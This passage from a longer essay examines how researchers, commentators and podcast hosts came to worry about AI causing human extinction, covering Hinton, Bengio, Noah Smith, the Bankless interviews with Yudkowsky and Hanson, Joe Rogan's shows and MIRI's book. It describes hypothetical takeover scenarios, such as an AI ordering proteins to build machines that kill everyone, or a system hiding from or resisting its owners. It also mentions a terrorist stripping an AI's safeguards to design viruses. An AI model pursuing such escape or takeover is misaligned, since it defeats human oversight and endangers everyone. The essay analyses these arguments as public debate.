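Hinton's best-known estimate has a less technical basis. In December 2024 he told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Earlier that year he had explained that his own view was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure to take account of people he respected who thought the danger was smaller. That is a reasonable way to use other people's judgment, but it means the estimate partly reflects his colleagues' opinions. If Yann LeCun, who once worked in Hinton's laboratory,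 became less sceptical of the danger, Hinton's estimate should rise even without new evidence about AI.

Bengio explains much more fully how a researcher can know the argument and carry on as before. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of superhuman AI, before it came out in 2019. He writes that he understood the danger intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably look so different from existing systems that nobody could design safeguards for it yet. He was glad that other people studied safety, and kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately. His account is consistent with the public record, since Popular Science had turned to him in 2015 for its article against the alarm.

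When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the computing power, training time and data. This bothered him especially because he had spent more than two years on a new method that might provide the reasoning these models lacked. If the gap was already closing without it, human-level AI could be near. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

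As his concern grew, Yoshua Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told TIME, in its profile *Yoshua Bengio*, that the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning you had been building a bomb. It took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Bengio blames some of the delay on psychology. Researchers want to believe they are doing good, and those who have built their careers and identities on AI find it painful to consider that their work could be hugely destructive. It is easier to dismiss the thought or accept a reassuring argument. He also writes that concern for the future of his grandson, then 20 months old, made the thought harder to ignore.

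I suspect few readers will doubt that such barriers exist, but they may have mattered less in Bengio's case than he thinks.

In 2019 Bengio had a good reason for calm, because he thought advanced AI was a long way off. When that estimate no longer held, he changed his mind within about four months. Explaining his earlier calm as denial also doesn't show that he is right now. Anyone can accuse an opponent of denial, and a researcher who has publicly changed his mind has a new self-image to protect. Bengio largely concedes this, and includes himself among the people who should examine the emotions behind their certainty.

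### Hofstadter's older fear

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book on minds and self-reference that drew many young readers into AI. He later criticised the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and sceptics of deep learning often cited him. In a podcast interview posted in June 2023, he described the "traumatic experience" of having his core beliefs collapse, and said he thought machines would soon eclipse humans.

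He had believed that the mind was far more complex and mysterious than the new programs suggested. In excerpts from the interview, he was also baffled that signals travel through a language model in only one direction (though the program does process each word it has produced before generating the next). He would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network, and he concluded that he had been naive.

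Hofstadter thought it conceivable that machines would destroy humanity, but he wasn't sure. Much of his distress was instead about people becoming insignificant beside something far more intelligent.

Hofstadter's fears about AI predated ChatGPT. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023), a forum post that brought the interview to wider notice, points out that he had been expressing similar fears in private since at least 2014. Years before ChatGPT, he told about 20 Google engineers that he was "terrified". He feared then that fairly simple methods would reproduce human creativity and make it seem shallow, so he could think GPT-3 was a poor program and still dread what its successors might reveal. The newer programs made what he feared seem closer, and he began to talk about it publicly.

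### Noah Smith's tenfold revision

Noah Smith is an economist whose blog, Noahpinion, has about 441,000 subscribers. His change of mind is unusually well documented because he wrote down his views before, during and after it.

Smith (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, argued that large language models had no plausible way of ending humanity because they could only talk, and only when told to. A model might teach a terrorist to make a weapon, but so would a determined search of books and the web. A reader objected that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the current chatbots, and that these chatbots mattered as a milestone toward more powerful systems.

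In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) was still "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He already knew the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and answered that a species too frightened to invent anything would stagnate. On 5 January 2026, Liron Shapira released a debate with Smith on *Doom Debates*, a podcast devoted to that danger, and billed Smith as an optimist.

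Five weeks later, Smith published *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), with a subtitle saying that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its own hands. Readers asked what had changed his mind. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he first answered that his rabbit had been sick and he was in a bad mood, then gave a better reason. In 2023 he had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and one that is easier for a machine to learn because a computer can check whether the code works. Language models could now act as well as talk, because they could write and run software with little supervision.

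He described three disasters that this might make possible. He thought an extermination by robots was still some way off, since AI would for years need people to act for it in the physical world. He thought AI could also starve people by shutting down the software that runs farm machinery when few humans remembered how to repair it, though a rival company's AI could probably help. His greatest fear was a terrorist who removes an AI system's safeguards and uses it to design deadly viruses and take over automated laboratories to make them.

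Smith cited a test of practical virology questions. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The result is troubling, but answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. He also consulted GPT-5.2, whose answer was that AI did not yet replace experiments on new viruses. Smith admits he is no expert in biology.

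The post contained no probability. Smith gave his figures in a second interview, which Shapira released on 17 March as *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*

| Smith's view | What would happen | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, as Shapira recalled it and Smith agreed | human extinction | 0.1% |
| Earlier, as Smith recalled it in March | collapse of civilisation | perhaps 1% |
| March 2026 | extinction or collapse, mainly through people misusing AI agents | about 10% |
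| March 2026 | extinction or collapse caused by a superintelligence | much as before |
| March 2026 | a collapse with no recovery | no figure |

The tenfold rise is from 1% to 10%. Smith gave no new figure for extinction alone, so it is unclear how much he has raised that estimate. His 10% is also not strictly a p(doom), because it includes a collapse from which the survivors might rebuild. Shapira suggested 5% for permanent doom, and Smith replied that he didn't know enough about the question to give a useful number.

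Smith got the 10% figure by first asking several AI models, which started at 1.5%, and then "badgering" them with further considerations until their estimates rose to 10%. He then looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, saw one cluster of answers near zero and another near 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second group were right. The two sources may not be independent, since language models can repeat published polls, as Kauk suspected of the models he surveyed. The figure is best read as Smith's way of saying that the danger no longer seems small. He told Shapira, whose own figure is about 50%, that the difference between their estimates had no bearing on the direction policy should take.

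Smith's reasons also differ from the standard argument. He fears AI agents because they are obedient. He had expected that as agents became more powerful and worked alone for longer, they would start to go wrong in ways that warned people, or would stop following orders. Instead they kept doing what they were told. He calls such a system a genie and thinks it is more dangerous than a godlike superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have little reason to kill anyone. If alignment only means making a system pursue its user's aims, a perfectly aligned agent would help a murderer kill.

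Smith therefore finds it reassuring when AI agents misbehave. An unreliable agent is less useful to a terrorist, and a small disaster can frighten governments into action, as the Oklahoma City bombing did with fertiliser sales. By this reasoning, the attack on Hugging Face four months later was partly good news. But a warning only helps if the first disaster is small enough to survive and somebody acts on it. The argument is also reassuring only to people who share Smith's view that humans are the main danger, since anyone worried about AI systems escaping control would take an escape as evidence that they can.

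### People who saw the same machines and stayed unpersuaded

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, drew the opposite conclusion from the same language models, mainly because he thinks they are a dead end. He argues that a program trained on text can't plan properly and lacks even a cat's understanding of the physical world, so a system capable of taking over would need a design that nobody has yet. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He still rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would build a different kind of AI.

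His predictions about what models can learn from text have a mixed record. In early 2022 he said that no language model would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer that sort of question. If his new company succeeds, he will have removed his own reason for thinking that dangerous systems are far away, and will have to rely on his other claim, that engineers can build safe limits into them.

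Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since 2008. He thinks progress comes from many small improvements by many organisations that learn from one another, so no single system is likely to leap ahead of the rest of the world. He repeated this argument on the Bankless podcast in 2023 and remains a sceptic. The close competition among AI companies since then supports his view. It is a strong argument against a sudden takeover by one machine, but a much weaker one against people gradually losing control to many machines.

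Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, signed the same letter as Bengio in March 2023. He worries about what criminals and careless companies will do with unreliable AI. He considers extinction very unlikely, mainly because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. He still denies that today's systems have general intelligence.

Newport, another sceptic, thinks some people in AI safety treat the arrival of superintelligence as an article of faith. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he compares them to scientists who solemnly discuss the dangers of resurrected dinosaurs, and whose colleagues would laugh if their only reason for expecting dinosaurs was that genetics was moving fast. This is a fair complaint about anyone who merely extrapolates from past progress, but it is less fair to Bengio, who pointed to a particular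 weakness that he had worked on for years and saw shrinking. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi accepts that AI will be hugely capable but expects it to threaten people's jobs and not their lives, according to Shapira in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*.

### What did the persuading

The abilities of new AI systems were the main reason people changed their minds, but they persuaded only those who already accepted the rest of an argument for concern. Hinton and Bengio accepted that a superhuman machine could be dangerous but thought it was far away, until ChatGPT and similar systems changed their view of the timing. Smith had considered bioweapons in 2023 and dismissed the risk because a chatbot could only talk, so agents that could act removed his objection. The same evidence did little to change the views of Hanson or Marcus, because better chatbots don't address their main objections,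 which are about how suddenly one system could pull ahead and how hard people are to kill.

Colleagues seem to have had less influence. Bengio praises a lecture in which Hinton explained why digital minds would surpass human ones, but Hinton gave it in May 2023, about two months after Bengio signed the letter. Smith mentions that the economist Chad Jones had come to think the worst effects of AI might arrive before the best ones, but he presents this as agreement with a view he already held. When Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved credit for foreseeing AI agents, Smith said his opinion of Yudkowsky had gone down because the relentless focus on superintelligence had made it much harder to convince policymakers that anything was wrong.

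These accounts rely on what people said about themselves, and Smith's interview shows how unreliable that can be. Shapira asked what figure he would have given a year earlier if he had been thinking about the same danger. "Probably about ten percent," Smith replied, which would have meant he had hardly changed his mind. He then explained that this was what he would have said if he had known what agents would be like.

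Shapira suggested a simpler explanation, that Smith had neglected the danger from viruses because he was concentrating on superintelligence. Smith agreed. But in his 2023 post he had listed bioweapons second among the ways humanity could die and spent a paragraph on whether chatbots would help terrorists make them, so he had considered the danger and rejected it. Later in the interview he said he had not expected agents to stay obedient for so long, which fits his old posts better. In about a month he had attributed his change of mind to a sick rabbit, coding agents, choosing the wrong scenario and the unexpected obedience of agents. All four explanations may be partly true, but without the dated posts a biographer would probably have repeated only the most recent one.

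Reporters can distort the story further. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that. He had said the situation was emotionally challenging.

The famous cases are also a biased sample, because a person who becomes more frightened makes a better story than one who calms down. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lowered its estimate of the risk from about 5% to 1%, partly out of doubt that companies could keep paying for the chips and energy that AI needs. One reader asked how the post's reasons justified such a large drop. In another forum post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%, here's why*, the writer had become more hopeful on one point over the past year because recent incidents had made laboratories and officials pay attention. The post still gave developers only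 a 30% chance of catching a rogue superintelligence in time.

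## How long podcast interviews spread the argument

Hinton, Bengio and Smith had known the argument for years before they took it seriously, but many podcast listeners first heard it in one sitting, from a guest who talked for an hour or more with a host they already liked. The best record of such an encounter comes from Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency and finance. Its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in February 2023 and were still discussing their reactions on air two months later.

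Yudkowsky had been working on the dangers of superintelligence for about 20 years and had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment. The podcast Bankless released its 98-minute episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* on 20 February, three months after ChatGPT came out. It was the hosts' first episode about AI, and they expected to discuss safety for a while and then connect it to crypto by asking, for example, whether they were building a system of money and property that machines might one day turn against people.

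### The interview

Adams began by saying that ChatGPT had written him a poem he found heartfelt, and asked how worried people should be about it. Yudkowsky said not at all, because it wasn't smart enough to do much harm. Listeners who expected a crank heard him reassure them about ChatGPT when he could easily have frightened them.

He then defined superintelligence in terms that crypto investors would know. Ordinary investors can't reliably beat the market price of Microsoft shares, because the price already reflects whatever they know. Chess players are in the same position against a strong chess engine, since any move they prefer to the engine's will be worse. By his definition, a superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity at everything. The definition is clear, but listeners who accept it must also accept that no plan to outwit the machine can work. They can then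 dispute only whether anyone will build one and what goals it would have.

Adams asked how people would experience a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that they mostly wouldn't, because they would be dead. "What?" said Adams, and laughed. Yudkowsky described a system that emails a laboratory an order for proteins, pays somebody to mix them, and uses the result to build microscopic machines that kill everyone in the same second. Hoffman, Adams's co-host, asked to go over the ideas again more slowly. When he suggested that an AI might enslave people, Adams corrected him: "Murder, David. Kill all of us." After little more than 20 minutes with Yudkowsky, Adams was already explaining Yudkowsky's position to Hoffman.

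Both asked why a machine would kill anybody. Yudkowsky said it needn't hate people, only care about something else and have a use for their atoms. He used evolution to explain why its makers couldn't prevent this. Natural selection shaped humans only to spread their genes, yet it produced creatures that had no idea what genes were and that now use condoms. Training could likewise leave a machine with wants that match its makers' aims only in the conditions it was trained in. Evolution is an example of a process that optimised for one thing and produced minds that want another, but we can't infer from it how far a trained system's goals would stray. Unlike natural selection, developers can deliberately look ahead, test a system and retrain it.

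Adams asked whether this was the consensus view and invited Yudkowsky to give the critics' best argument. Yudkowsky said it was not the consensus. In his opinion, the eminent scientists who made fun of the danger hadn't engaged with the arguments, and the critics who did know the arguments lacked the security engineer's habit of looking for ways a system could fail. So the hosts heard about Yudkowsky's critics only from Yudkowsky. Adams did better near the end, when he asked whom else they should interview. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano as the main technical critic and also suggested Robin Hanson.

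Adams had meanwhile asked some questions for "the 10-year-old in me". He asked why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky said that nobody knew how to build a good one, and that the first very powerful system would kill everyone before anybody learned how. Adams also asked why the developers couldn't all agree to be careful, as governments had been with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky told the hosts to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from laundry detergent. The weapon spits out gold as it grows, until it gets too large and ignites the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate how large is too large. The analogy illustrates well why competitors might not stop, but it assumes the disputed point, that there is a size at which the atmosphere ignites.

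By then Adams had dropped his questions about crypto because they felt pointless. He compared himself to a patient with a terminal illness and asked how much time was left. Yudkowsky said it could be three years or fifteen, but he didn't really expect fifty. He had little advice for listeners beyond not making things worse, and he expected the episode to do more harm than good. Adams then had to read the show's legal disclaimer, which warns that crypto is risky and that listeners could lose everything, and Hoffman remarked that it was apparently not as risky as AI.

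### "An existential crisis"

Adams and Hoffman recorded their introduction after the interview. Adams told people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis, and said he was leaving the episode "shaken". He wanted to refute Yudkowsky but admitted that he didn't know enough to disagree. That is a weak reason to believe an argument, because people often can't answer one they have just heard, whether or not it is sound.

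Hoffman was surprised that the interview had hit Adams so hard. He said he usually thought "Oh, whatever, okay" about such things and went about his life. But Bankless (2023) told YouTube viewers that the conversation "sent us into an existential crisis", and in April Adams said on air that Hoffman had suffered one too. Adams also recalled Yudkowsky telling them, in effect, to spend time with their loved ones, and insisted that he wasn't exaggerating. Yudkowsky gave no such advice in the interview, and even said that he wouldn't keep fighting if he had literally no hope.

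The day after the interview came out, the hosts published Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), a 31-minute conversation about it. They normally kept these for paying subscribers but released this one free, explaining that "the fate of humanity might depend on it." They discussed why an AI couldn't simply leave Earth and ignore us, and Adams put the question to Yudkowsky in a follow-up session on Twitter. Yudkowsky agreed that a machine that cared about people even slightly would spare them. But he thought slight concern was as hard to build as complete concern, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time still needs all of Windows 11.

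That reply works if someone has to put the concern into the AI deliberately. The hosts' listeners reasonably objected that an AI trained on human writing might absorb human values from it. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would probably understand a good deal about human values, but that nobody knew how to make that understanding govern its decisions. He is right that knowing what people value is different from valuing it, but this doesn't settle whether training could produce a weak, imprecise concern by accident. By his own account, a weak concern would be enough to save us.

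Other listeners dismissed him as the latest prophet of doom. Yudkowsky replied that if you knew only that people had said nuclear weapons and AI would destroy the world, and that nuclear weapons hadn't, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that AI will at a third. The rule adds one to the number of times an event has happened, adds two to the number of times it could have happened, and divides the first by the second, which here gives (0 + 1) / (1 + 2). After ten failed prophecies it would give a twelfth. His point was that nobody can learn how AI works by counting prophets or analysing their psychology. This is right, but it applies equally to people who believe him. Adams told him that his sincerity was part of what had made the episode so disturbing, but his sincerity doesn't show how AI works either.

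Hoffman eventually stopped raising objections because he felt he was entering "the bargaining phase of death". His joke implies that objecting is a symptom of grief, and Adams's comparison with a terminal patient similarly implies that the guest is like a doctor whose diagnosis is probably correct. A listener who accepts either comparison has a new reason to distrust any counterargument they think of.

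The interview alarmed Adams, but the argument wasn't new to him. He had already read a lot of Yudkowsky's writing and had heard him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018. Soon after the interview, he gave three causes for his alarm: hearing the full account of alignment after a long gap, Yudkowsky's sincerity, and his own sense that what Yudkowsky described was now on the horizon. ChatGPT probably contributed to that sense, as it did for Hinton and Bengio.

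Much less is known about the audience. An undated copy of the YouTube page shows 294,537 views, but that count excludes people who listened to the audio version and doesn't show how many viewers reached the end. The writer Richard Hanania reported being "taken aback", "like many people". In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he credits some of Yudkowsky's success to his exasperated manner, as if he were having to explain the end of the world yet again. The hosts also sold the episode as a digital collectible, and Bankless told buyers that 10% of the proceeds went to MIRI.

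### Hanson's answer

Adams and Hoffman decided they had to find someone with a different interpretation. Bankless released *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023) on 17 April. Hanson hadn't gone through the earlier episode, but he knew Yudkowsky's position from their long dispute.

Hanson broke the scenario into the assumptions it needed. An AI system that starts out no more powerful than many others has to find a way to improve itself. The method has to be far better than anything the rest of the world has, work on nearly every kind of task, and keep working until the system has improved perhaps ten-billion-fold. The system's owners have to miss all this until it can hide from them or resist them. It also has to become an agent with its own plans, and its goals have to change radically. Hanson thought each of these assumptions was unlikely and the combination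 very unlikely.

Multiplying the probabilities of these assumptions as though they were independent makes the scenario look less likely than it is, because some of the assumptions make others more likely. For example, a system that had improved itself ten-billion-fold would presumably have little trouble hiding. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't depend on the system's goals changing, since he claimed in February that nobody knows how to put the right goals in at the start. The list is strongest as an objection to the idea of a sudden leap.

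The hosts pressed Hanson with what they had learned from Yudkowsky. They brought up evolution and argued that children at least start with some of their parents' values, whereas an AI would start with none. Hanson replied that companies would build AIs to do jobs that people do now, so the machines would have to resemble people in many ways, and that language models already did. But he also said that children have never stayed close to their ancestors' values. People from a thousand years ago would be horrified by us, he argued, and our own descendants, human or artificial, will probably end up just as strange to us, perhaps much sooner than we expect.

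Hanson argued that our AI descendants wouldn't kill us for the same reason people don't kill pensioners and take their savings, although they easily could. The same laws protect everybody's property, so anyone who joined in would have to worry about being next. If there are many AIs and they need law to keep the peace with one another, people could retire under its protection. Neither host raised a weak point in the analogy, which is that workers have parents they love and expect to grow old themselves, while an AI will never become a human pensioner. The AIs could also agree on laws that protect only AIs.

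Partway through, one of the hosts said he found the last assumption the hardest to believe and hadn't understood why, in Yudkowsky's argument, the AI suddenly destroys humanity. Yudkowsky had spent much of the February interview on that question. Two months after an episode that, according to the show, had caused an existential crisis, at least one of its hosts couldn't reconstruct the step the whole argument depended on. If someone who had prepared for the interview, taken part in it and discussed it afterwards couldn't do this, a listener who heard it once while driving may have remembered the conclusion without the reasons for it.

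Hanson opposed the March open letter calling for a six-month pause, and said he would oppose a pause even if governments could enforce it. He thought researchers would learn little in six months, so the pause's real purpose was to give governments time to make it permanent. He compared this with nuclear power, where regulators kept raising safety requirements until it could no longer compete on cost. This argument appealed to the hosts, who like new technology and distrust central control. Hoffman estimated that the AI debate took 45 or 50 minutes, about half as long as Yudkowsky had been given, before the conversation moved on to aliens.

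### What the format adds, and what research supports

Long interviews give a guest time to build an argument step by step. Yudkowsky had to define superintelligence before describing the scenario, and make the evolutionary comparison before the claim about goals. A five-minute television slot would have had room for only the conclusion and perhaps one analogy. The extra time probably makes the argument more persuasive, though this is conjecture. But the host's confusion in April suggests that people can sit through a long chain of reasoning without retaining it.

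The evidence is better on the effect of raising objections and answering them. In 1999 the persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled the results of many experiments and found that messages persuade better when they raise and rebut opposing arguments than when they ignore them. Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without rebutting them were the least persuasive. This suggests that a friendly interviewer who asks the obvious questions, as Adams did, helps the guest more than one who just agrees. That is an extrapolation, because O'Keefe's experiments mostly used advertisements and short texts rather than 98-minute conversations.

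A host can also react on the listener's behalf by showing fear. In July 2025 the comedian Theo Von asked Sam Altman whether somebody should slow AI down. Von said he sometimes got scared to use AI tools because he didn't know who would end up with his personal information (Fortune, 2025). Many listeners probably share that fear, though it is about privacy, not extinction. I know of no experiment that tests whether a podcast host's reaction to a warning about AI changes what listeners believe.

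Surveys show that listeners trust podcasts. In a Pew Research Center survey from late 2022, 87% of Americans who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. About 31% trusted it more than news from other sources, and 15% trusted it less. These results show that listeners are receptive, but the questions were about news in general, and trusting a host doesn't mean accepting everything a guest says.

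Alarming titles and clips tend to attract more clicks. In 2023, Robertson and colleagues analysed thousands of headline tests from the website Upworthy and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by about 2.3%. No one has shown the same for podcast titles, but producers behave as if it were true. Bankless opens its Yudkowsky episode with a clip in which he says he hears "the last winds start to blow". The clip leaves out the earlier part of his answer, where he says he hopes AI progress will stall for ten years.

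Titles can oversimplify reassuring interviews too. According to the sequel's title, we are not going to die, but Hanson told the hosts explicitly that he wasn't saying nothing could go wrong. An hour and a half of conversation may leave room for doubt that is lost when someone chooses a title.

Guests also appear on more than one show. Yudkowsky was on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast within about two months of the Bankless episode, and Hanson appeared on both Hanania's podcast and Bankless. A person who follows several such shows may hear one man's argument three times and feel that three sources agree. Laboratory studies have found for decades that people rate repeated statements as more likely to be true. Repeated guest appearances could plausibly have this effect on podcast audiences, but this has not been tested.

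### Joe Rogan

Joe Rogan reaches a far larger audience than Bankless. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that he had 14.5 million followers on Spotify. He interviews comedians, fighters and athletes as well as technology executives, and AI often comes up in conversations with guests who have no connection to it.

In September 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Elon Musk told Rogan on his show that he had spent years trying in vain to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI. When Musk returned in early 2025, he gave an 80% chance that AI would bring great advances and a 20% chance that it would be dangerous. A few weeks later the comedian Andrew Schulz asked Rogan whether he was concerned, and Rogan repeated Musk's figure and said that even 20% made him nervous, according to Sportskeeda.

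That May he told the American football player Aaron Rodgers that he was "real scared". EssentiallySports makes clear that he was talking about people losing their work and sense of purpose, rather than their lives. In June he spent about 12 minutes of another episode on AI safety and was appalled that a bill in Congress would block AI regulation for ten years.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came on the show in July 2025. He told Rogan that his p(doom) of about 99.9% was another way of saying that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. If he is right, people build superintelligence anyway, and losing control of it means disaster, then disaster is nearly certain over a long enough period. Somebody who doubts that permanent control is impossible, or that losing control means disaster, has no reason to accept a figure close to 99.9%.

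Later that month Rogan said that "odd people" run the top AI companies, according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Says OpenAI’s Sam Altman Comes Across Like He’s Running for President*. He also said that Altman had seemed like a politician, though a very nice one, when he visited in 2023.

Optimists have had long interviews too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, told Rogan in December 2025 that he considered a takeover by machines "extremely unlikely". TweakTown reported the interview under a stronger headline, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never going to happen'*. In May 2026 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued on the show that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly good. *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) describes AI more as an aid to everyone's thinking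 than as a replacement for people. Both guests make money when AI spreads, so listeners have as much reason to discount their reassurance as they do a laboratory's warnings.

Only one of Rogan's statements, the 20% figure, can be clearly traced to a guest. He named Musk as his source within weeks of hearing it. Even this shows only where he got the number, not where he got the worry. Yampolskiy may have deepened that worry but can't have started it, since Rogan had called himself nervous and scared in the months before their interview. Rogan was also alarmed by an article he mentioned to his guest Evan Hafer on a 2026 episode. Its author, Matt Shumer, who works in AI, had compared the moment to the first weeks of COVID-19, when people in the West heard about a virus in China and carried on as usual. Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Says AI Could Make Humans Obsolete* describes the exchange. It came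 after Huang's reassurance, which evidently hadn't settled the matter for Rogan.

Rogan's worry about AI has lasted through guests on both sides, which doesn't fit very well with the common claim that he believes whatever his last guest told him. Andreessen appeared in November 2024, just after Trump's election, and complained at length about how the Biden administration wanted to regulate AI. About seven months later, Rogan was dismayed that Congress might stop anyone from regulating it. His specific concern keeps changing, though, from a 20% chance of some unspecified danger to lost jobs, then to the character of the executives. A listener could follow him for years without hearing him say whether he thinks AI is likely to kill everyone.

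### The Diary of a CEO

Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur, hosts *The Diary of a CEO*, whose YouTube channel had more than ten million subscribers by the end of 2025. In June 2023 he released what he billed as an emergency episode, in which Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, warned about AI. He interviewed Hinton in June 2025 and Yampolskiy that September, and Stuart Russell and Bengio had also appeared by the end of the year.

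Bartlett's choice of guests is much narrower than Rogan's. Distinguished scientists disagree about the danger of AI, as LeCun's career shows, but a regular viewer in the second half of 2025 would have heard one after another describe it, and could easily have concluded that they agree. Bartlett's titles also make the danger sound more certain. He called the Hinton interview "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!", which is hard to reconcile with Hinton's usual estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction.

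This run of interviews doesn't show that Bartlett's own beliefs changed, because a host who had merely noticed that frightening episodes do well would book the same people and write the same titles. Only his own dated statements, preferably from before the viewing figures came in, could show which explanation is right.

### Shows built on disagreement

Some hosts argue with their guests. In April 2023, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky for four hours, looking for reasons why AI might not kill everyone. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* points impatient listeners to a stretch of about 69 minutes in which the two debate Patel's main reasons for thinking doom unlikely. Listeners hear much of the argument Yudkowsky made on Bankless, and also learn where an informed sceptic stops agreeing. Patel nevertheless summarised the interview as Yudkowsky explaining why Patel was wrong. If O'Keefe's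 findings carry over to podcasts, a sceptical host whose objections all get confident answers may help the guest's case even more than a frightened host does.

Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates* is entirely about the disagreement. Shapira is alarmed about AI himself, but his listeners know that from the start. His questions can also draw out information that a friendlier interviewer would miss, as they did with Noah Smith. In a debate of about two hours, Shapira pressed Hanson on the scenario that Hanson had described largely unchallenged on *Bankless*. He then analysed the debate in a separate episode, where he could answer Hanson's arguments without a reply.

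A debate also favours whoever thinks fastest, and listeners may remember who won more clearly than why. Reported series avoid some of these problems. *The Last Invention*, which the audio company Longview launched in October 2025, features interviews with people who want to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, people who want to stop it, and people who expect it to come and want to prepare. A reporter can check a claim from one interview and put it to the other side before anyone hears it, which none of the live interviewers could do. But listeners hear only the parts of each interview that an editor selected to suit the story. If a step in someone's reasoning is missing, they can't tell whether the guest skipped it or the producer cut it.

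## A book, a film and paid online video aimed at the general public

Joe Rogan and the hosts of Bankless invited people who worried about AI because they wanted an interesting conversation. In 2025 and 2026, people who were already worried began spending money to spread their concern to the general public. For about a decade before that, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The people these donors supported found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

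This spending did little to make extinction a leading public concern. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, sees a "massive awareness gap". But some people may rank extinction low because they have heard the argument and find job losses easier to believe in, and hearing it again won't necessarily change their minds.

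MIRI, the non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, spent roughly 2000 to 2022 on technical research into building smarter-than-human AI safely. MIRI (2025) says it has since turned to raising an alarm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts MIRI with the "incrementalists", who think moderate language keeps academics, companies and officials listening. MIRI, he writes, thinks the public is sick of careful phrasing and might turn against AI if somebody stated the case bluntly. He adds that both camps sincerely believe their own message and also think it is better publicity.

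### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published their first mass-market book, a blunt version of their argument, on 16 September 2025. Bensinger had promised in May, in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, that it would address "the widest possible audience". Soares gave its length as about 60,000 words in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*.

The title is a conditional statement. The authors write that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and roughly today's understanding of AI, and they say they are not exaggerating. They also call the situation "not hopeless", because nobody has built such a machine yet and people can still prevent it. A reader could therefore fully accept the title's claim and still have a low p(doom) if they expected governments to stop the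 work in time.

Much of the case rests on the idea that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. An engineer who designs a bridge knows what each part is for, but AI developers run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the system performs well, and researchers can't reliably read its aims off those numbers. This is a good reason to think that nobody can be sure what aims a superintelligence would have. To conclude that it would kill everyone, a reader must also accept instrumental convergence and believe that no safeguard would hold the first time it mattered. A reader who doubts either claim can still think that building the machine would be reckless.

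The book calls for governments to halt the race by international agreement, and MIRI published a draft treaty on the book's website when it was released. This proposal is less developed than the book's warning, because MIRI's staff are still working out how inspectors could verify what the most powerful computer chips are doing.

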